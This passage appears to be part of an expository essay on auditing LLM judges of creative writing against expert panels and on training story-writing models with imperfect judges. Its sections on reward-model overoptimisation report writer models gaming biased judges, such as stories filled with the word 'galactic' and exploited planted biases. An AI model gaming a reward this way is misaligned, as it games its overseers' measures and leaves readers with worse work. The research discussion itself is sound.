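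On the flawed pairs, the judge clearly falls short of the maximum possible agreement, because even the top of its interval is below the lowest value that maximum could have. Each time the judge chooses the less popular story in a pair, it lowers its total agreement by at most one pair, so a shortfall of 12 percentage points over 200 pairs means that it did this at least 24 times.

The developer can't conclude that the judge is at fault on the top-range pairs, because the maximum attainable score is uncertain. The judge's 57% would be 13 points short if the maximum were 70%, but only one point short if it were 58%. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, similarly flag a model of brain activity only if its score is significantly below the lower limit of the best attainable score.

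The judge hasn't passed either. Random guessing would score 50% on average, which is at the edge of the judge's interval, so these votes barely distinguish a judge that may be perfect from one that guesses.

The number of unanimous votes would help show whether the maximum is 58% or 70%. All eight editors should agree on about 33 of the 200 pairs if it is 58%, but on only about 12 if it is 70%.

### Why the judge can't claim a difference of taste

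Some weeks later, the editors vote again on 50 of the top-range pairs and make the same choice 80% of the time. Since two different editors agree only 58% of the time, most of their disagreement comes from lasting differences in taste. Someone could defend the judge by arguing that it too has its own taste.

Hume's exception for blameless differences covers only qualified critics. On the flawed pairs, the editors showed that they can see what other competent readers see, so their differences over excellent stories deserve respect. The judge missed many of the same flaws, so it hasn't shown that it qualifies. When it prefers one excellent story to another, it may be responding to the writing, or it may have overlooked whatever makes the other story better.

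*Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003) proposes a measure that fits this reasoning. It is a ratio that combines two abilities necessary for expert judgment, telling different cases apart and treating similar cases alike. A judge that always repeats its verdicts shows only the second. Having both is still not enough, because a reader who always prefers the story with more adjectives is consistent and tells stories apart, but on the wrong basis.

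The failure on flawed pairs doesn't prove that the judge's top-range choices are bad. If nearly all its mistakes involve contradictions between distant scenes, its preferences about prose style could still be sound. The developer should check this by scoring each type of flaw separately. With 50 pairs of each type, the margin of error is about 13 points, so she will detect only large differences between types.

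She therefore concludes that the judge shows discernment failure on the flawed pairs, and she draws no conclusion about the top-range pairs. Next, she should find or train a judge that detects the flaws and run it on the same top-range pairs. If it scores clearly above 57% on them, the old judge was missing something in the excellent stories too.

### From results to a diagnosis

The table gives a diagnosis and the next measurement for each combination of results.

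| Experts | Judge at the maximum | Judge below the maximum | Judge systematically biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | No failure found. Test smaller differences in quality. | Discernment failure. Score each type of flaw, then try a better judge. | The judge follows something other than quality. Change only that feature and count the reversed verdicts. |
| Disagree, but repeat their own choices | Taste limits the score. Have the judge forecast each expert's votes. | Mixed: experts differ in taste, and the judge misses what they share. Collect more votes and retest on agreed pairs. | Mixed: experts differ in taste, and the judge imposes one preference. Compare its choices with those of each group of experts. |
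| Disagree, and don't repeat their own choices | No verdict. Replace the panel unless it is consistent on flawed pairs. | Mixed: the votes are noisy, and the judge misses the little that experts share. Have experts vote several times and retest on their usual choices. | The bias is real, but the votes say little else. Remove the bias, then collect steadier votes. |

One judge can belong in several cells. The audit's judge is below the maximum where experts agree and provisionally at the maximum where they have stable differences. A judge can also be biased despite reaching the maximum. The judge that chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs may be an example. In such cases researchers should use the column for bias, because the bias can do harm even when the score is good.

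If the experts can't reproduce their own votes even on flawed pairs, the panel needs replacing, because even the best possible agreement with it says almost nothing about the judge. If they are inconsistent only in the top range, the stories may be too close in quality, and a new panel would probably be inconsistent there too. Forced choices can also make votes inconsistent. Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters select every answer they find reasonable, so an editor could mark both stories as acceptable winners.

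Published results are not always enough to choose a cell. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), experts agreed closely about whether answers were valid, with kappas between 0.82 and 0.91, and the judge's kappa with their combined labels was 0.82. That puts the study in the top row, but a judge that performs like a person can still be below the attainable maximum. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, two annotators gave an image the same label only 57.6% of the time on average, and the judge agreed with individual annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. Choosing between the two lower rows would require each annotator's repeat labels.

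If the judge scores texts instead of choosing between them, a correlation can't show whether the judge is too strict or too lenient. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, therefore also reports the average size of the difference between the judge's grades and the reviewers', and separately checks whether the two agree on who passes.

The developer might also consider formally testing whether the judge can replace an editor. *AltRA-Test* recommends a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.2 for such a test. On her top-range pairs, alpha is only about 0.16, because two editors agree on 58% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance. On the flawed pairs, alpha is about 0.64, so she can use the test there.

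### How many pairs and how many experts

With one vote per pair and a score near 57%, the margin of error on the judge's score is about 14 points for 50 pairs, 10 for 100, 7 for 200 and 3.5 for 800, so halving it takes four times as many pairs. A hundred flawed pairs would have been just enough to detect this judge's 12-point shortfall, since the margin would have been 9 points. In simulations for *AltRA-Test*, where annotators chose among four labels, the test detected that a judge was better than the humans 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. Tasks with only two answers, like choosing the better story, need more items.

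More pairs can't make up for having too few experts. If the judge's agreement with individual editors varies across the profession with a standard deviation of 5 points, a panel of eight editors leaves a margin of error of about 3.5 points however many pairs they read, while a panel of twenty leaves about 2. A small panel can also hide how divided people are. For about a quarter of the conversations in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), raters were almost evenly split on whether the conversation was safe. Three to five raters could easily have missed this, according to the paper.

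An audit of a judge depends on how far the experts agree, which a study with one vote per pair can't measure. When the goal is to rank systems, though, it seems sensible to favour more texts over more votes. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had judges re-examine 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models' answers. When three judges from different companies all picked a winner, all three contradicted the user 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements with the user were independent. The judges may share a bias, or some users may have made odd choices that any competent judge would reject. Han and Kim point out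 that one user vote per comparison isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

For an audit like the invented one, 200 pairs of each kind and at least eight experts is a reasonable minimum. Reading is the main cost. At the $20 per story that Chakrabarty and colleagues paid, having eight editors read the 400 stories in the top-range pairs would cost $64,000. The developer could instead make 200 pairs from 40 stories, using each story in ten pairs, for $6,400. But one unusual story would then affect ten pairs, so the pairs would no longer be independent and the margins would be wider.

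### Allowing for uncertainty on both sides

The editors' agreement rate is also an estimate. With eight editors and 200 pairs, it has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points from the choice of pairs alone. Agreement on the top-range pairs could therefore be between 55% and 61%, which widens the range for the attainable maximum from 58–70% to about 55–73%. Agreement on the flawed pairs could be as low as 79%, which is still above the judge's 76%.

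The bootstrap is a practical way to combine these uncertainties. A computer draws 200 pairs at random from the original 200, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates both the editors' agreement and the judge's score. It repeats this thousands of times. If the judge falls short in nearly every repetition, the shortfall probably doesn't depend on which pairs were in the sample. When pairs share stories, the computer should draw stories instead of pairs.

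Resampling only the pairs treats the eight editors as if they were the whole profession, so the computer has to resample the editors too. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, show how much this can matter. They compared two simulated models using conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value, which is the probability of seeing such a large difference by chance, was 0.019 when the resampling ignored who gave each rating and 0.045 when it kept track of the raters.

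Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, resamples the rows and columns of a data table separately, which here means the pairs and the editors. Owen and Eckles (2011), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, note that no exact bootstrap exists for this kind of data and that resampling both usually overstates the variance a little. Schütt and colleagues explain the excess and correct for it. Resampling both at once counts random noise three times, so they combine three separate results:

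corrected variance = 2 × (variance from pairs + variance from experts) − variance from both

Suppose the judge's top-range score has a variance of 3.1 squared percentage points when we resample only pairs, 4.4 when we resample only editors and 8.8 when we resample both. The corrected variance is 2 × (3.1 + 4.4) − 8.8 = 6.2, which gives a margin of about 5 points instead of the 6 from the uncorrected 8.8.

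When the computer draws the same editor twice, it must not compare the two copies of her votes with each other. They would agree on every pair, which would make the panel look more united than it is.

### Fixing the rules before seeing the results

People can interpret the top-range result to suit their preference for keeping or replacing the judge, because its 57% is close to the lowest possible maximum, 58%, but well below the highest, 70%. The developer can prevent this through preregistration, which *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) defines as specifying what you will do and what you expect to find before carrying out a study.

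For this audit, she should write down at least five things:

- the texts, the experts, and the number of first and repeat votes
- the exact judge, including its instructions and settings
- how to count ties, refusals and unreadable answers
- what counts as falling short, such as a judge whose whole interval lies below the interval for the editors' agreement
- what counts as stable, such as experts repeating at least 75% of their choices, and as unstable, such as repeating fewer than 65%

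Results between the last two thresholds should lead to more repeat votes, not to a diagnosis.

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) treats a judge as the model plus the rubric, the prompt template, the method of generating the answer, the program that reads the verdict, and the software that runs the model. Changing any of these creates a new judge. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), judges decided whether answers were accurate. More detailed instructions lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1. A developer who tries several prompts on the audit pairs and reports the best result will overestimate how well her judge performs. She can avoid this by choosing the prompt on other pairs.

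Han and Kim froze their prompt, sample, hypotheses and analysis code before requesting any of the verdicts they would analyse. They disclosed that they later dropped one of the six planned judges for a practical reason, after seeing results from three of the others.

They had also predicted that the judges would rank the nine competing systems much as people did, with a median rank correlation above 0.8. The median was 0.67, so they reported that the prediction had failed. Leaving out the worst judge would have raised the median to 0.78, which is close enough to 0.8 that someone who hadn't fixed the threshold in advance might have called the rankings stable.

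## Supervising a writer once the cause is known

Once a developer knows why her judge stalls, she still has a writer to train. If the judge lacks discernment, she can improve it or use it only for questions it answers well. If experts disagree about excellent stories and the judge is already as accurate as that disagreement allows, more work on it won't help, and she has to change what she trains the writer to do. Human supervisors face the same choice, for example when a teacher has a student who already writes better than she does.

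### What a weak judge can still do

Suppose a writer produces 16 drafts and a supervisor keeps the one she scores highest. If quality and scores follow bell curves, the draft she keeps will on average be better than a random draft by

gain = r × s × 1.77

Here *r* is the correlation between her scores and shared quality, and *s* is the standard deviation of shared quality among the drafts. The highest of 16 random values lies about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The winning draft has that lead in score, and *r* is the fraction of it that carries over to quality.

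In the invented set of top stories, shared quality had a variance of 0.25, so *s* is 0.5. The experts in this table come from the panel that disagreed mostly because its members' tastes differed.

| Who chooses | r | Gain from the best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| One expert | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Better judge | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Average of ten experts | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Perfect judge of shared quality | 1.00 | 0.88 |

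The better judge achieves three times the gain of the weak one when choosing among the same drafts. It also chooses better than a single expert, whose choice is affected by private taste and noise. Yet its correlation with any one expert's ratings would be only 0.23 (0.6 × 0.38), which a developer could easily mistake for failure.

Extra drafts are a poor substitute for a better judge. The weak judge would gain 0.32 by choosing from 1,000 drafts, about as much as the better judge gains from four. Averaging many people's ratings won't necessarily help either. In Kaufman's study, the average rating of more than a hundred students correlated at only about 0.24 with the poets' shared standard. Those students would gain 0.21 here.

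### Why bias does more damage than random error

The formula covers a single choice, but in training the writer learns from thousands of choices, and its next drafts resemble the winners. Random errors favour different features in different comparisons, so they leave no pattern to learn, but a consistent bias favours the same feature every time, and the writer learns to produce it.

Suppose a story's quality depends on its craft and its ornament, and that a little ornament does little harm but too much ruins the story. Two judges assess craft equally well, but one adds a random error to each score, while the other adds a bonus for ornament and overlooks the harm. The random errors and the bonuses each vary as much as craft does, so both judges' scores start with a correlation of about 0.7 with craft. In each round, the writer produces 16 drafts per prompt and shifts its average to match the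 winners. The harm is 0.2 times the square of the increase in ornament.

| Rounds | Quality under random error | Quality under bias | Biased judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.62 | +0.55 | +1.2 |
| 4 | +2.5 | +1.25 | +5.0 |
| 8 | +5.0 | 0 | +10.0 |

After one round, a test could barely distinguish the two judges. After eight, the biased judge's writer has returned to its starting quality, although its score has risen by ten points. Real writers don't gain the same amount in every round, but their quality often rises and then falls.

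Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this by using one large reward model in place of human opinion. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised text against them. They prove that if a judge's errors are independent of quality and both follow bell curves, quality always rises with the judge's score, but more slowly. If the correlation between score and quality is 0.2, each extra point of score brings 0.04 points of quality. In their experiments the large model's score rose and then fell, so the smaller models' errors must have been of another kind.

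For choosing the best of *n* drafts, the true score followed the formula

true score = d × (α − β × d)

where *d* measures how far the selected texts have moved from the writer's usual output, α is the initial benefit and β the damage. The score peaks at *d* = α / 2β. The column for the biased judge above has the same form, with rounds in place of *d*. Larger judges did less damage. A penalty for moving away from the starting point, a common safeguard, gave no better result than stopping early.

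A stronger writer didn't exploit a weak judge more. Writers with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best true score at nearly the same distance from their starting points. That is mildly reassuring when the writer is more capable than the judge. But Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, and they warn that their results may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a judge. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a similar design with a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard, and proposes a law that also covers the amount of preference data.

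A story writer can go wrong in the same way. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained one against the judge that Fein and colleagues had built from Reddit votes (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*). The judge's score kept rising over 200 training steps, but the writer's score on a separate creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. By then almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

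A judge's bias does harm only if the writer comes across the feature it rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy judges in training, describes an experiment that planted eight biases in judges. Writers exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two.

### Improving the judge or narrowing its task

Training can make a judge better at predicting experts' choices, as it did for the judge trained on professional edits. Developers are now building such judges to train writers. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) used examples from stronger models to teach a judge to reason about story preferences, then used the judge to train a storytelling model. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Meta's researchers (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead reward a model according to rubrics that they align with human experts.

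Even a better judge needs monitoring during training. In a parallel experiment on counselling replies, Baldo and colleagues collected about 15,000 pairs of replies showing the habits that the writer had used to exploit the judge, and added them to the judge's 30,000 original pairs. The retrained judge was about as accurate on test pairs as before (78.6%, compared with 78.5%), and a new writer exploited it too, mostly through different habits. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs doesn't show how reliable a judge will be while a writer is optimising against it. Editors should therefore read samples of the writer's latest drafts during training, and the developer should stop if the editors rate the drafts lower while the judge's scores rise.

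Narrowing the task means using the judge only for questions on which it has passed a test. The developer in the invented audit might find that her judge catches contradictions within a scene but misses those between distant scenes. She can then use it to check individual scenes and have people or another judge check for contradictions between them. She should also avoid vague questions. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* found that small judges with assistant training did not interpret "more creative" consistently and favoured the longer story when asked for the more creative one.

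The narrowest useful task for the judge is to check drafts for flaws that experts agree on. Every draft without those flaws gets the same reward, so the judge's standard of excellence can't influence the writer. Experts don't agree about every kind of flaw, so the judge should check only for the kinds on which a test has confirmed their agreement.

A short list of flaws is safer than a long one. *Checking the Checkers* reports that leaving criteria out of a rubric made results only gradually worse, while reversing the criteria cut the score from 23.4 to 2.9. Omitting a flaw leaves the writer unchanged in that respect, but listing a virtue as a flaw steers the writer away from good writing.

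Even a flaw that a program can count may get worse if the reward omits it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) measured how often story-writing models repeated phrases. Training on ordinary rubric scores raised the repetition score from 11.5 to 13.6. A version that compared drafts in pairs and introduced the training material in a planned order lowered it to 7.5, though the comparison doesn't separate the effects of those two changes.

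A fixed list can't anticipate every bad habit, so Baldo and colleagues had a language model extend it during training. Every five steps, the model read 32 recent drafts with their scores and could describe one new habit that the reward model seemed to encourage. Another model then checked every draft for the listed habits and took off half a point for each one it found. The writer's benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5, nearly six points above the result without penalties. A language model scores that benchmark, so the gain may be smaller for human readers. The method also keeps the original reward model, so any bias the list doesn't cover remains.

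Rewarding only the absence of flaws risks making the writing bland. Once a draft passes, improving it earns no further reward, and the surest way to avoid a failed metaphor is to write none. This approach suits news summaries better than fiction. For fiction, it works best as a filter, with another method choosing among the drafts that pass.

### How averaging can choose nobody's favourite

When experts disagree, the usual approach is to average their opinions. Suppose three experts rate four stories. Each expert loves one style and is lukewarm about the other two. The fourth story blends all three styles.

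| Story | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Average | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare | 9 | 4 | 4 | 5.7 | 44% |
| Ornate | 4 | 9 | 4 | 5.7 | 44% |
| Comic | 4 | 4 | 9 | 5.7 | 44% |
| Blend | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 67% |

The blend has the highest average score, although every expert rates another story three points higher. A writer trained on these averages will produce blends for everyone.

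Learning from pairwise choices makes this worse. The last column gives each story's share of wins when the experts compare it with the others, counting a tie as half a win. In each comparison with another story, two out of three experts choose the blend. If the blend were weaker and every expert gave it a 5, its average would fall to the lowest of the four, but it would win as many comparisons as before because 5 is still higher than 4.

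Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that ordinary reward models behave this way. With enough data, a reward model fitted to pairwise choices with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks texts by their average chance of winning a comparison, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count. This rule doesn't account for how strongly people feel, so a reward model would put even the weaker blend first.

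The blend is a reasonable choice for a magazine that can print only one story and wants to disappoint nobody. It makes less sense for a writing model, which can give each reader a different story. If each expert got a story in her favourite style, the average rating would be 9 instead of 6.

### Predicting who will like what

A judge can keep the experts' disagreement instead of averaging it away. In distributional preference learning, the judge predicts a mean and a spread of scores for each text. The chance that text *a* beats text *b* is then

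P(a beats b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

where μ is a text's mean score, σ its spread, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If *a* leads by one point and both spreads are 0.5, the judge predicts that 92% of people will choose *a*. If both spreads are 3, it predicts 59%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also calculate the share of variation in scores that the texts explain. They tested this on chatbot replies that raters had compared for either helpfulness or harmlessness. The share was 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness, but 0.53 when they combined the two datasets without telling the judge which question the raters had answered. So the method detected a hidden division of opinion, but it doesn't distinguish inconsistent raters from raters with different tastes.

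Someone has to decide how to turn a predicted spread into a reward. The researchers suggest scoring each text cautiously, by the low end of its predicted range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time, while a model using the cautious score preferred it 13% of the time. For fiction, the same rule would be a mistake because it would score the blend at 6 and every other story at 4, favouring the compromise even more strongly. Rewarding the high end would favour stories that somebody loves, but a writer could then succeed by pleasing one predicted reader with odd tastes.

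In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue that a distribution of votes is not enough, because a designer needs to know who disagrees and why. Their system learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new text. The designer specifies the makeup of a jury, and the system repeatedly draws annotators who fit it, predicts their ratings and combines them. For the four stories, a jury with two seats for readers like A and one for readers like B would choose the spare story, with an average rating of 7.3.

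The system predicted individual ratings of toxic comments with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels. When 18 moderators of online communities chose their own juries, the verdict changed on 14% of comments. The choice of jury therefore mattered for toxicity, but nobody has shown that the method can predict editors' reactions to excellent stories. It also requires many ratings from each editor, and a writer can exploit errors in the predictions.

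The simplest jury is a single editor, whose standard a model could learn much as a magazine follows its editor's idea of good fiction. According to the selection formula, in the panel whose disagreement was mostly taste, using a judge that perfectly tracked shared quality to select from 16 drafts would gain 0.88 points for every editor. A judge that perfectly tracked one editor's lasting preferences would gain 1.97 points for her, but only 0.40 on average for the others.

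Choosing one reader therefore makes sense when the story is for her or for people who share her taste. It also makes the target clear enough to test, since researchers can ask her to judge the results. But the writer takes on her blind spots, and someone has to justify choosing her, which is harder for a model with millions of users than for a magazine that readers can stop buying.

### Rewarding variety among good drafts

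If experts can't agree which of several good stories is best, a supervisor can reward the writer for producing different ones and let readers choose. *Creative Priming* (2026) does this by scoring drafts in groups and multiplying each draft's quality by its difference from the rest of its group. Suppose two drafts both score 0.8 for quality. One is nearly a copy of the others and scores 0.2 for difference, so its reward is 0.16. The other scores 0.9 for difference, so its reward is 0.72. Because the scores are multiplied, a bizarre draft with zero quality gets no reward, however different it is.

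One version of the reward also passes the quality score through an S-shaped curve centred on a threshold. A draft two units below the threshold gets 0.12, a draft two units above gets 0.88, and a draft three units above gets 0.95. The judge's score therefore affects the reward much more when it separates bad drafts from good ones than when it separates good drafts from each other, which suits a judge that is reliable on weak texts but unproven in the top range.

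A writer rewarded for variety can easily fake it. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) rewards differences in genre, tone, style and named entities such as people and places. It also tests a penalty for using an unusual number of names, because a writer could otherwise earn the reward by filling a story with them. Unpredictable writing can also be incoherent. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, both methods of making a writer less predictable produced so many incoherent stories that the results failed a quality threshold set in advance.

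*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that models with little or no training after pretraining produced more varied text. But models with more of this later training scored higher when the measure also accounted for quality. A developer measuring variety should therefore count only the different drafts that are worth reading.

Quality and variety can improve together. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) made stories more varied for most of the model families it tested, and in three of them the method also got the highest score from an automatic judge of writing quality. But that judge may have its own bias, and rewarding variety doesn't correct it. A writer can produce sixteen very different stories that all share a fault the judge overlooks. This remedy also shifts part of the judge's work to whoever has to read the drafts.

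### Learning from admired books instead of verdicts

A supervisor who can't rank excellent drafts may still know which authors she admires. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, used authors' books instead of a judge to train a writer. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words. They had GPT-4o describe what happens in each excerpt, then trained a separate copy of it for each author to turn the descriptions back into that author's prose.

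Students from leading MFA programmes wrote competing excerpts of up to 450 words in the same authors' styles. Then 28 MFA readers and 516 college-educated general readers chose the better excerpt in each pair without knowing who wrote which. The researchers also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro without this training, using a prompt with 20 sample excerpts and a description of the author's style.

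| Share choosing the model's excerpt | Prompt only | Trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| MFA readers, writing quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, writing quality | 57% | 70% |
| MFA readers, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

The paper reports odds ratios, which look more dramatic than win rates. For writing quality, they rise from 0.13 to 1.87 among MFA readers and from 1.82 to 5.42 among general readers. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the model's excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. Because a reader must choose one or the other, the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, so 1.87 corresponds to a win rate of only 58%, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 63%.

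The change among MFA readers is still large, partly because the training removed habits they disliked, such as clichés. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of those from the trained models. General readers had preferred the models' prose even with its clichés, so a developer who consulted only them would have seen much less need for the training.

MFA readers also agreed unusually well about the quality of these excerpts, with a kappa of 0.67. Given how often they chose each side, two of them would have agreed on about 84% of pairs, which puts the attainable maximum between 84% and 91%. It therefore isn't safe to assume that experts always disagree about accomplished prose. The evidence is limited, because each of the 30 model excerpts appeared in three pairs and only three MFA readers judged each pair.

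The comparison also favoured the models, which trained on an author's complete works while the students received 20 excerpts. Both sides worked from a detailed outline of the content, so neither had to invent a plot, and 450 words are too few to test whether a writer can keep a story coherent. The method copies an existing standard, so it offers no way to surpass the authors it imitates or to judge which of two new drafts is better. The researchers argue that training a model on an author's books to imitate them should not count as fair use under US copyright law, so a developer may need permission.

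Imitation alone doesn't always work. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model on 25,000 popular Reddit stories, and its stories lost coherence and got stuck in loops. When they trained it against a language-model judge instead, its stories won more comparisons with human stories, but more than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. About 30% were overwritten, a fault almost absent from the other methods' stories.

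They got a better balance by combining the judge with a second model that learns to tell human stories from the writer's. The writer's reward is the judge's verdict multiplied by the second model's estimated probability that a person wrote the story. If ominous endings become too common, the second model can use them to identify the writer's stories, and the reward falls. The second model keeps learning during training, so it can respond to habits that nobody predicted. With this method the writer won 22% of comparisons with human stories, up from 2%, and its stories remained varied.

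This kind of training can be unstable, and its results depend on what the second model is given. Given full stories, the second model relied heavily on their length, and the writer's stories swung between long and short. Summaries of plot, style and tone worked better. A more basic limit is that the second model rewards resemblance to people's stories rather than quality. A writer could lose reward for finding a better way to tell a story than anyone in the collection had.
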